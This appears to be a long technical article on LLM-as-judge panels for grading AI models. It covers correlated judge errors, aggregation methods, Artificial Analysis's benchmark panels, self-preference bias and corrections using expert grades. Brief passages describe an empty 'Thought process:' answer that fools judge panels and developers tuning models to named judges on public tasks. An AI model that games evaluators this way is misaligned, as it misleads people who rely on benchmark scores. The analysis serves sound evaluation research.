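A majority vote chooses label 1. A method that uses each judge's record but assumes the judges err independently also chooses label 1, and gives it a probability of 96.8%. The true probability is 3.8%. Judge 3 rarely sides with judge 2 against judge 1, and this combination of votes is 25 times as common when the true label is 0 as when it is 1. The judges' separate records don't show this.

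The example is extreme because judges 1 and 3 are usually wrong. A majority vote on this panel would be wrong 84% of the time, and any evaluator with a few correct labels would notice. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise when every judge is better than chance. Suppose the judges split on bad memos but nearly all vote the same way on good ones, usually "good" and occasionally "bad". A nearly unanimous "bad" vote then suggests that the memo is good, because a bad memo would have divided the judges. A method that assumes independence will get these cases wrong however many judges it has.

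The researchers tested the method with six judges, three of which were also on Kohli's panel. The method learned from the votes alone, without correct labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

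Gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are large, but the method needed votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items to reach them, far more than the 220 public tasks in GDPval. The paper's main results also don't include the best single judge, which beat the majority on three of Kohli's four datasets.

### Separating quality from shared taste

CARE, the method from Zhao and colleagues, splits the relationships between the judges' scores into two parts. One part describes links between particular judges, such as two models that tend to agree regardless of the output. The other describes a few influences that the judges share, which may include quality, length and style. CARE then treats one of these shared influences as quality and uses it to score the outputs.

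Some of what CARE finds looks plausible. In a set of peer reviews from a machine learning conference, one influence that CARE did not treat as quality had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. CARE also helped against a crude trick in which an answer consists only of a phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted that empty answer as correct 67% of the time, while one version of CARE never did. With some other phrases, that version still accepted about 40% to 50% of the answers.

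The largest improvement that Zhao and colleagues report for CARE is a 26.8% cut in error relative to a majority vote, on one dataset of chatbot answers. A plain average also did much better than a majority vote there, and CARE's error was only about 9% lower than the average's. On pairwise verdicts from Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 51.7% with a majority vote, 55.1% with an average and 58.0% with the better version of CARE. On a set of preferences from Reddit, one version of CARE beat a majority vote, 69.5% to 62.6%, but the other did worse, at 54.3%.

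The panels had 11 to 20 small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Weak judges may leave more room for improvement, so the gains might be smaller with the stronger models that evaluators would choose for expert work.

### When a judge breaks

RoPoLL, from Acharya and colleagues, deals with a different problem. Software has to extract a score from each judge's written answer, and it may record a zero if the answer has the wrong format. Averaged over 13 judges, this happened on 0.6% of items in one dataset and 3.4% in another. For the smallest judge, it happened on 33% of the second dataset's multilingual items.

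RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median to stop one such zero from pulling down the panel's score. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. Suppose a memo deserves 2.5 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.5 for clarity. Three judges give it those scores, and a broken fourth judge gives it 0 and 5. The average moves to 1.9 and 3.1, while the geometric median stays at 2.5 and 2.5.

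Acharya and colleagues tested this by replacing up to half of the scores with bad ones. RoPoLL's error was about 19% lower than the plain average's when the bad scores were random combinations of the lowest and highest marks, but the average was the better choice when the errors were ordinary random noise.

The method assumes that sound judges are right on average and that broken ones are in the minority. If all the judges overrate long memos, their scores will cluster around the wrong value, and the geometric median will be wrong too. Acharya and colleagues report correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges and calculate that, for typical panels, the benefit of adding judges levels off at two or three. RoPoLL therefore protects a panel against a faulty member, but it doesn't resolve Kohli's objection.

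### Did the two sides test the same thing?

Kohli also tried three ways to improve on majority voting, with little success. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Another gives more weight to judges that did better on labelled items. Across the four datasets, neither recovered more than 10.5% of the shortfall. Dawid–Skene reached that figure on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. The third method used the error correlations to choose the weights. It recovered 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI panel 2.5 points worse, so Kohli considers it unstable.

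None of these is CARE, RoPoLL or the Ising model. Dawid–Skene assumes independence, which CARE and the Ising model do not. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, citing *From Many Voices to One* (2025), an earlier version of CARE, but did not run it. The positive results come from other datasets and, for CARE, from weaker judges. The measures also differ, because Kohli measures the share of the gap to independent voting that a method closes, while the others measure improvement over simpler ways of combining votes. A 10-point gain could close most of that gap or a small part of it, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Balasubramanian and colleagues report how large the gap was.

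Kohli's counts suggest that the limit is less strict than "two votes" implies. The nine judges were unanimously wrong on 29 MNLI items, and no method that uses only the votes can distinguish those from the 290 on which they were unanimously right. But those 29 items account for only 2.9 percentage points of the panel's 28% error rate. At least one judge chose the right label on 949 of the 1,000 items, so a method that always chose a correct judge when there was one would score 94.9%, slightly more than the prediction for independent voting.

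The effective number of votes applies when an evaluator averages the judges' votes with equal weight. The Ising results show that patterns of agreement can hold more information than an average uses, but whether they hold much more on Kohli's items is an open question. Li and colleagues have published the votes of their 32 judges, so researchers could run CARE and the Ising model on them and compare both with the best single judge.

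### From labelled items to expert work

All of Kohli's tests had a short list of possible answers and a correct label, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ when judges assess longer, open-ended work. The RewardBench test, in which judges chose between two chatbot answers, is closer to expert comparison, as are Yang, Hou and Yang's tests. Acharya and colleagues used scores for open-ended chatbot answers. Judges were far from independent in all three. But a chatbot answer is much shorter than a consulting memo, and none of these studies used slide decks or spreadsheets.

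Longer work could raise or lower the correlation. A memo gives judges more to disagree about, such as whether a useful warning makes up for a weak recommendation. It also has more features, such as formatting, that judges may share a taste for. In Soumik's formatting test, four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown to the same content in plain prose, so a majority vote among them would keep that preference. The results apply most directly to rubrics, where a judge decides whether a memo meets one criterion, because that is also a choice between fixed labels.

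Shared errors are harder to measure in expert work because experts disagree about the right answer. If a single expert's verdict serves as the correct label and the expert is wrong, every judge that chose the better memo is marked wrong. The judges' errors then look correlated even if the judges are independent. Suppose nine independent judges each pick the better memo 90% of the time, and the expert does so 82% of the time, the figure estimated earlier for GDPval. The measured error correlation would be about 0.51, and the panel would appear to be worth about 1.8 independent votes. Using the majority verdict of three such experts as the label would raise that only to about 2.3.

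Even a few wrong labels can make the errors of accurate, independent judges look correlated. On a benchmark with 4% wrong labels, independent judges with a true error rate of 5% would show an error correlation of about 0.40, close to the 0.44 that Kohli found on RewardBench. Some of the RewardBench correlation could therefore come from wrong labels. This explanation is weaker for the language-inference items, where each label came from 100 people and the judges together were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on the clearest cases.

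An evaluator could ask several experts to compare the memos in a sample of pairs on which the LLM judges were unanimous, without telling the experts the verdict. If the experts often agree with each other but disagree with the judges, the judges share a mistake that adding similar judges won't fix.

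## Artificial Analysis: a three-model panel in a public ranking

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes rankings of them. Having professionals grade GDPval costs at least $79,000 per model, and the company ranks dozens of models, so it reran GDPval's 220 public tasks with LLM judges instead of experts to create GDPval-AA. It also runs AA-Briefcase, which tests work on long business projects, and Harvey LAB-AA, which uses legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. All three benchmarks now use a panel of three LLM judges from different companies, but in different ways.

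| | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220, public | 91, private | 120, private |
| Method | Comparisons | Rubric checks and comparisons | Rubric checks and a search for invented facts |
| Judges' makers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Anthropic |
| Judges per verdict | One, drawn from the panel | One, drawn from the panel | All three |

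### From one judge to three

In GDPval, an expert compares a model's work with a professional's, while in GDPval-AA a judge compares the work of two models. At first the only judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which marked each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 led the early ranking with 1428 Elo points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399 and GLM-4.7, an open model from China, with 1185. The article comes from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI and discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. No Google model ranked first, so any self-preference by the judge wasn't overwhelming, but a smaller bias could still have ranked Google's models higher than experts would have.

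Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI, wanted Artificial Analysis to stop reporting GDPval-AA. In April 2026 he wrote that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing" (quoted in gentic.news, *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'*, 2026).

Two months later the company replaced the single judge with a panel. In its June announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) also raised the number of turns a model may take on a task from 100 to 250 and reset the Elo scale so that human performance was at 1000. Because of the reset, ratings from before and after June can't be compared directly, but the gaps between models can. On the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* just before the change, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1890 points and GPT-5.5 had 1769, a gap of 121. With the panel they had 1638 and 1531, a gap of 107. Those gaps correspond to win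 rates of 67% and 65%, so the new judges hardly changed how these two models compared. However, the higher turn limit could have hidden a larger effect, and neither model came from the maker of the old judge.

### How a comparison becomes a rating

In one GDPval task, a concierge at a golf club must explain how to book stays for new members. Each model attempts the task once, in an isolated computer environment with web search and tools for writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes what happens to the finished PDFs.

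First, software chooses which two PDFs to compare. Early on, it spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. Once the models have rough ratings, it favours pairs with similar ratings, because those comparisons are more informative. Bramley objected that adaptive pairing in schools can preserve the effects of early luck. The objection applies to the second stage here, but the balanced first stage should reduce the problem.

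Next, the software removes the models' names and randomly labels the PDFs Submission A and Submission B. It then draws one judge from the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, and decides which submission better answers the request. Documents are supplied as both text and page images, so the judge can see problems that extracted text would not show, such as a misplaced screenshot. Random labelling cancels position bias only on average, since the judge sees each pair in a single order.

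If a task contains audio or video, the software always sends the comparison to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those files directly. Gemini is effectively the only judge on these tasks, so no other company's model can offset any bias it has.

Finally, the company fits a rating to every model from all the verdicts together, counting each tie as half a win for both sides. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and measures the others relative to it. It calculates 95% confidence intervals with a sandwich estimator, which gives valid standard errors even when the statistical model isn't exactly right. Each model attempts each task only once, so an unlucky run affects every comparison that uses that submission. The original GDPval study ran each model three times.

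### A correction for unreliable judges

Version 2.1 replaced the plain Bradley-Terry model with a variant called Crowd-BT, designed for paid crowd workers, some of whom click carelessly. The standard form adds a number η for a grader's quality:

P(grader prefers i to j) = η × s_i / (s_i + s_j) + (1 − η) × s_j / (s_i + s_j)

The s terms are the Bradley-Terry strengths. With probability η, the grader gives the verdict a perfect grader would give, and otherwise gives the opposite verdict. Suppose A should beat B 75% of the time. A grader with η = 1 will prefer A 75% of the time, one with η = 0.9 will prefer it 70% of the time, and one with η = 0.5 will prefer it 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If every grader has a separate η, the fit gives careful graders more weight and gives no weight to those with η = 0.5.

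Artificial Analysis, though, says its own version sets η for each type of comparison rather than for each judge. GDPval-AA has one value, fitted on past judgments, and AA-Briefcase has one for each kind of verdict. A shared η can't give GPT-5.6 Sol more weight than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it widens the gaps between ratings. In the earlier GDPval example, a model was better than its opponent on 90% of tasks, but graders who were right 82% of the time gave it a win rate of only 76%. Setting η to 0.82 recovers the 90% and increases the model's lead from about 200 Elo points to 382. The order of the models should change little, and the company reports that it was "largely preserved".

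Crowd-BT corrects for random mistakes but not for shared preferences. If all three judges consistently choose the submission with more headings, their verdicts will fit a single ranking well and η will be high. Giving each judge its own η could make the bias worse. If two judges favored headings and the third ignored them, the third's disagreements would be treated as mistakes and its verdicts would get less weight.

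### Checks and comparisons in one rating

AA-Briefcase comes closer to a real job than GDPval's self-contained requests. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group built four projects, each lasting several weeks. The projects contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. A model might have to find the right sales figures in this material and build a board presentation from them.

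Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* divides the grading into three parts. Pass-or-fail rubric checks cover things like whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. For analytical quality, a judge compares two models' submissions and picks the more thorough and better supported one. For presentation, a judge picks the more professional one. The judge can call a tie in either comparison.

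To combine the parts, the company converts the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches. Software picks the winner of each match by comparing two models' rubric results, much as Benton and Gallacher created artificial comparisons from examiners' marks. No judge takes part in this step, so Crowd-BT has nothing to correct. But any mistakes judges made in deciding which checks each submission passed carry over into the matches.

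A ranking alone would not show how often the models fell short of the rubric. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall rating but passed every rubric check on only 3% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The comparisons reward qualities that are hard to write as checks, such as presentation. The models that did best on presentation often inspected their own pages before submitting them. Fable 5 did so an average of 21 times per task, compared with about 0.1 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These inspections probably contributed to the better presentation, since GPT-5's win rate on GDPval rose after OpenAI prompted it to inspect its work in the same way.

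As in GDPval-AA, one judge decides each comparison. One judge also decides each rubric check, and a given check always goes to the same judge. This keeps a judge's strictness from affecting the ranking, but it does not remove any bias towards models from the judge's own family.

### What drawing one judge gives up

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 prefer submission A, and Gemini 3.8 Flash prefers B. A majority vote would choose A every time. If the company averaged all three verdicts, A would get two thirds of a win. The actual design draws one judge at random, so A has a two-thirds chance of getting a whole win. Over thousands of comparisons, drawing gives the same average result as averaging, and each comparison costs a third as much.

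Drawing one judge per pair is a good tradeoff for an overall ranking. Suppose the company has the budget for 3,000 verdicts. If three judges each grade the same 1,000 pairs, and their errors are as correlated as in Kohli's test on MNLI, the 3,000 verdicts are about as precise as 1,700 independent ones. Drawing one judge for each of 3,000 different pairs avoids that overlap. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they had judges take turns.

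The drawback appears on individual items. The record for the pair above contains one verdict, either "A wins" or "B wins", and doesn't show whether another judge would have disagreed. The company therefore can't outvote an odd verdict with two others or send split decisions to a person. The record also can't be used to calculate how often the judges agree, how many independent votes the panel is worth, or which judges tend to make the same mistakes. Methods like CARE and the Ising model won't work on this record either, because they need several judges' verdicts on the same item.

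The company could recover much of this by sending a few hundred pairs to all three judges. It could also check for self-preference, without collecting new verdicts, by fitting separate ratings for each judge. If Claude models rated 40 points higher under Claude Opus 5 than under the other two judges, that would be a warning sign, though only human verdicts could show how much of the difference was deserved.

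### Families with a judge and families without

Artificial Analysis says it uses a panel in AA-Briefcase to reduce judges' bias towards their own model families. How well this works depends on which families are competing. Suppose that Claude, GPT and Muse (Meta's model family) are equally good, and every judge adds 15 percentage points to its own family's win rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply a judge, but Meta doesn't.

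| Judge's maker | Claude's win rate against GPT | Claude's win rate against Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 50% |
| Google | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 55% |

When Claude is compared with GPT, the two judges' biases cancel. When Claude is compared with Muse, one judge in three favours Claude and none favours Muse, so Claude gains a third of the 15 points, or 5 points. GPT and Gemini would have the same advantage over Muse. Every family with a judge would therefore lead every family without one by 35 Elo points, and collecting more comparisons would make this false lead look more certain.

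Averaging all three judges' verdicts would leave the edge unchanged. A majority vote would increase it to 7.5 points if the judges voted independently, because majority voting magnifies any small advantage, whether or not it is deserved.

The top scores in the current ranking are close enough for this to matter. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. The confidence intervals are about 26 points either way, so random error alone makes the order uncertain. Subtracting 35 points from Claude's score would lower it to 1831, behind the other two.

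The fifteen-point figure is an assumption. Awuni and colleagues measured family preferences of 3.4 to 8.4 points in open models. Divided across the three judges, these would amount to about 8 to 20 Elo points here, still enough to affect a 9-point lead. But having a judge on the panel doesn't guarantee a developer a high rank, since one of the three judges comes from OpenAI and none of the top fifteen entries does.

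Gemini alone judges audio and video tasks, so a 15-point preference for Google's models would give them the full 15 points against every competitor on those tasks. If one comparison in twenty came from these tasks, Google's models would gain about 0.75 points of win rate against Claude and GPT, or roughly 5 Elo points. That would have little effect on the overall ranking, but the same preference would badly distort a separate ranking of film editing tasks, for example.

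The effect on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's best-known number, is also small. The Index combines nine tests into one score, and AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of it. The AA-Briefcase scale from 0 to 100 spans 2,000 Elo points. A false lead of 35 Elo points on that test would therefore add about a quarter of a point to a model's Index score.

### Three judges for every criterion, and one for the facts

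Harvey LAB-AA grades each output against a rubric instead of comparing it with another output. For example, a model might receive the contracts of a company that is for sale and have to report which ones a change of ownership would affect. Each task's rubric has 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. When the benchmark began in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. In version 1.1, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade every criterion.

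Each criterion's score is the share of the three judges that passed it, so a score of one third or two thirds means the judges disagreed and someone should probably reread or rewrite the criterion. Artificial Analysis averages these scores for one of its measures, the share of criteria passed. Its headline score for a task is the share of judges that passed every criterion. If one judge passes all 55 criteria and the other two each mark one as failed, the task scores one third.

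This all-or-nothing rule is very sensitive to judges' mistakes. A judge that wrongly fails just 1% of criteria will find at least one fault in 42% of flawless reports with 55 criteria. Averaging three such judges' scores still gives a result 42% too low, because each judge makes its own mistakes. Taking a majority vote on each criterion first would reduce the error to under 2% if the judges' mistakes were independent. Real judges share errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the company already has the verdicts it would need to try this.

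The headline score also depends on a search for false statements, such as a reference to a clause that isn't in any of the contracts. One step lists suspicious statements, and a second re-examines each one and may dismiss it. If any material falsehood remains, the task scores zero. Harvey had found in its own studies that such errors strongly influenced which of two thorough answers lawyers preferred, so the rule has some basis in expert judgement.

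However, Artificial Analysis uses a single model for this search rather than a panel. It chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol after comparing several alternatives. The table below gives figures from its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* for the fifteen highest-ranked entries.

| | Entries | Criteria passed | Material falsehoods per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 90.5% to 94.4% | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Other companies | 7 | 89.3% to 96.0% | 0.36 to 1.68 |

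The OpenAI entries and the others do about equally well on the criteria, but even the worst OpenAI entry has a quarter as many falsehoods as the best of the others. OpenAI's recent models may invent less. But a checker from the same family may also overlook the kinds of mistakes that family tends to make, since a model that is likely to write a false statement may also be likely to accept it as true. A model from another company would have to repeat the search to separate these explanations.

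OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%, and Muse Wonder Full is fourth with 13.1%. If falsehoods are spread randomly over tasks and are independent of the rubric results, Muse's rate of 0.62 per task would put at least one in 46% of its reports. Without the rule, Muse would score about 24% and Astra for Law about 21%. This estimate is rough, since a report that satisfies every criterion may also be less likely to contain a falsehood, but it suggests that a single judge can determine which model comes first in a ranking advertised as using a panel.

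### What the company has checked

Artificial Analysis has looked for self-preference several times. Notes to a podcast with its founders, *Artificial Analysis*, report that the company tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively as the GDPval-AA judge and found no such bias. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) described Gemini 3.1 Pro as well calibrated against a panel of leading models. The company later reported "minimal self-preference" among the three judges that replaced Gemini.

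None of these statements includes a figure, so readers can't tell whether "minimal" means half a point or five points. Agreement with a panel is also weak evidence, because models can share mistakes.

There appears to be no published comparison of the GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase rankings with expert grading, although Artificial Analysis does check some of its other graders against human judgement. In August 2026, it changed the grader for three short-answer tests, citing the new grader's strong agreement with human judgement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those tests have answer keys, which make grading easier. A preference between two slide decks is harder to check, so comparison with expert grading is more important there.

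GDPval's own data support the panel only indirectly. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts somewhat less often than two experts agreed with each other, but it used a different model and prompt from the panel's, and it also had rubrics. A panel that did about as well would probably rank models correctly when the gaps between them are large, but it would be much less reliable for models 10 points apart.

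The human baseline introduced in June offers another rough check. GPT-5.5 was rated 531 points above the baseline, which implies that it would win about 95% of comparisons with a professional. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%, which would correspond to a lead of only 300 points even if none were ties. The two setups differ, experts may not have graded OpenAI's comparisons either, and Elo predictions are less reliable for opponents so far apart. But the discrepancy is what one would expect if all three judges preferred AI writing to human writing.

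Mollick raised the same issue when the panel began. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected that it was unclear how the company had established the human rating and that AI judges were still grading work on public questions. When the company launched AA-Briefcase two days later, the launch article gave no human scores, and Blockchain.News' *AA Briefcase Benchmark Reveals Claude Leads, Costs* (2026) reports that Mollick asked where they were.

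Given enough comparisons, a judge that agrees with experts even moderately more often than chance can separate strong models from weak ones, so his original claim that the benchmark is uninformative goes too far. His point about public questions is stronger. Anyone can read the 220 tasks, and the company names its judges, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks and keep the versions those judges prefer. The model's rating would then rise even if professionals saw no improvement. Adding judges would make this a little harder, but keeping the tasks private prevents more of it.

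In September 2026, the company added AA-Briefcase to the Index and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, to make the Index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in June, at 20%. Version 5.0 of the Index dropped it, and the company now reports it separately.

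## Using a small set of expert grades to correct model judges

Artificial Analysis could not tell whether its three judges share a bias toward headings even if it sent every pair to all three, because a real difference in quality would produce the same votes. To distinguish the two, an evaluator needs information from outside the panel, usually a sample of outputs that experts have also graded.

### What the votes can't show

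Suppose every judge on a panel prefers memo A, which has headings, to memo B, which doesn't, 64% of the time. That is a lead of 100 Elo points. A could be 100 points better. The memos could also be equally good, with headings earning a bonus of 100 points, or A could be 100 points worse and the bonus 200. If c is the bonus, and x is 1 for a memo with headings and 0 for one without,

A's apparent lead = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (x_A − x_B)

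Comparing more memos doesn't help estimate c, because raising c by 50 and lowering the quality of every memo with headings by 50 leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* and confirm it on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c. Position bias is an exception, because an evaluator can show the judge the same two memos in the other order.

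Statistical corrections for length or formatting therefore depend on an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues tested one such correction on answers built from true and false statements, some padded with empty elaboration. For five cheap judges, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the best answers that the ranking found. On real summaries, which people tended to rate higher when they were longer, the same correction lowered that share from 52% to 43%. CARE also depends on an assumption about quality.

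An evaluator can measure c without experts by showing the judge the same content with and without the feature, as Soumik did with padding and markdown. The quality terms then cancel out, provided the edit doesn't change the quality. This method only works for biases that someone has thought to test, while expert grades can also expose biases that nobody has identified.

A few trusted verdicts can prevent harmful corrections. Xu and colleagues applied their correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten or more verdicts, this rule allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 verdicts, it allowed only 59% of the helpful corrections.

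### Fourteen judges that missed bad feedback

The judges in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had a bias that voting barely reduced. The study used 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. In one exercise, a student has to swap the values of x and y but writes "x, y = x, y", which changes nothing. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or described code that wasn't in the program.

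Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, nearly 6,000 items, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it, since a judge with exactly those rates would be right on about 91% of items, close to the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything.

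Such a judge also makes good and bad models look more alike. Experts rated 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback as valid, compared with 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would report 93.2% and 95.0%, shrinking the gap from about 9 percentage points to about 2.

The researchers first tried a majority vote, accepting an item if at least eight of the fourteen judges called it valid. The table shows the error in the estimated share of valid feedback.

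| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from software problems. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, and each one made it harder for an item to reach eight votes. Repairing most of these verdicts cut the error to 4.8 points. The majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid items, because rejecting an item requires many judges to detect the flaw and usually only a few do.

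A minority veto gives those few judges more power. The rule that worked best rejected an item if at least four of the fourteen judges called it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Missing verdicts hardly affected it because they don't count as vetoes. Finding the best threshold required the human labels.

The veto's estimates were good partly because its mistakes offset each other. If 925 of 1,000 items are valid, it wrongly rejects about 42 of those and wrongly accepts about 52 of the other 75, so it overcounts the valid items by only 10. If 700 were valid and the judges' error rates stayed the same, its estimate would be 88% instead of 70%. A threshold tuned on good models could therefore greatly overestimate a poor one. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all fourteen judges, so even a veto by a single judge would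 have missed them.

### Fitting the judges' error rates

Jain and colleagues then estimated each judge's error rates and corrected for them. If g is the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a judge should report

share judged valid = g × (share of valid items it accepts) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid items it accepts)

Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 reported shares. The regression fits 42 numbers to these shares, one for each model and two for each judge. For models that experts have labelled, it also penalizes estimates that differ from the known values.

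Without any labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points, because it could attribute the judges' leniency to good feedback. Labels for one model made it about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Each test included only models whose labels weren't used to fit the regression.

The drop from 2.8 to 1.2 points overstates the improvement because 2.8 is the veto's largest error on any of the six models, while 1.2 is an average. With five models labelled, only one remains for testing, so that average covers six single errors. The six models were also so similar that using no judges and guessing that the sixth was as good as the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halved that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the comparison with a single judge's 17.6 suggests.

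The set of expert labels was also fairly large. Experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback of five models, some 5,000 items at a little over two minutes each, but comparing two consulting memos can take an expert more than an hour. The labelling is worth the time if the evaluator can reuse the labels for each new model, which requires the judges' error rates to stay the same from one model to the next.

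### Subtracting the judge's average mistake

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a more general correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that makes no assumptions about how the judge works. The evaluator averages the judge's grades over many items, then adds the average of the expert's grade minus the judge's grade on a random sample that both have graded.

Suppose an LLM judge compares a model with a rival on 2,000 pairs of memos and gives the model a win rate of 58%. On another 200 pairs from the same source, the judge says 60% and experts say 52%. The judge is 8 points too generous on the shared pairs, so the corrected win rate is

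58% + (52% − 60%) = 50%

The model and its rival now appear equally good. But the 50% is much less certain than the judge's large sample might suggest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance as the sum of two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's verdicts) / 2,000 + (variance of expert minus judge) / 200

The first part contributes a standard error of 1.1 points. Another million verdicts from the judge would remove almost all of it but leave the second part unchanged. The second part depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 48 of the 200, with the judge more favourable to the model on 32 and the experts on 16, the average difference is 8 points and the second part contributes 3.4. The same average difference could also result from fewer or more disagreements, as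 the table shows. The expert grades on the 200 pairs alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

| Pairs on which judge and experts disagree | Standard error of corrected win rate | With the best weight on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 24% | 3.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 34% | 4.2 points | 3.4 points |

In the middle row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, and the evaluator would have done slightly better by ignoring the judge. The evaluator can fix this by giving the judge less weight, which means multiplying all the judge's figures by a number between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. The best weight in the middle row is about 0.5, which gives a corrected win rate of 51%. The last row is close to the situation in GDPval, where the automated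 grader and the experts agreed 65.7% of the time. In that situation, 2,000 verdicts from the automated grader would add almost nothing to 200 from experts.

### Reusing labels for a new model

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction above can fail when an evaluator tries to save experts' time by using grades collected for one model to correct the judge's scores for the next. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of a model's real wins and 70% of its real losses. If the model should win half its comparisons, the judge's score is 60%, so the correction is −10 points. A better model that should win 80% would score 78% with the same judge. Subtracting 10 points would give 68%, which is further from 80% than the uncorrected score.

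Lee and colleagues instead use a formula that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true win rate = (reported win rate + share of losses recognised − 1) / (share of wins recognised + share of losses recognised − 1)

For the better model, this is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 80%, the correct value. The formula works as long as the judge recognises the same shares of wins and losses for both models. Jain and colleagues' regression needs the same condition. Self-preference would violate it, since a judge that favours its own model family will miss more of that family's losses. An evaluator who corrects Claude's score with labels from GPT's comparisons could therefore leave the bias in place.

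The formula also amplifies noise when the judge is weak, because its denominator is then small. For two evenly matched competitors, the judge must recognise at least about 85% of both wins and losses for the method to beat using the same expert hours for grading alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

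### How much expert work a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any correction could reduce the need for expert grades. They proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, one expert grade combined with unlimited judge verdicts can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Each expert grade then counts for at most two, so a correction can at best halve the number an evaluator needs.

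An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge marks ten answers wrongly. In the best case, the judge fails all ten bad answers and also fails ten good ones, so half of its 20 failing marks are wrong. The formula then gives 1.8, so 100 expert grades would be worth 180. With a judge like those in the programming study, which accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, they would be worth only 106.

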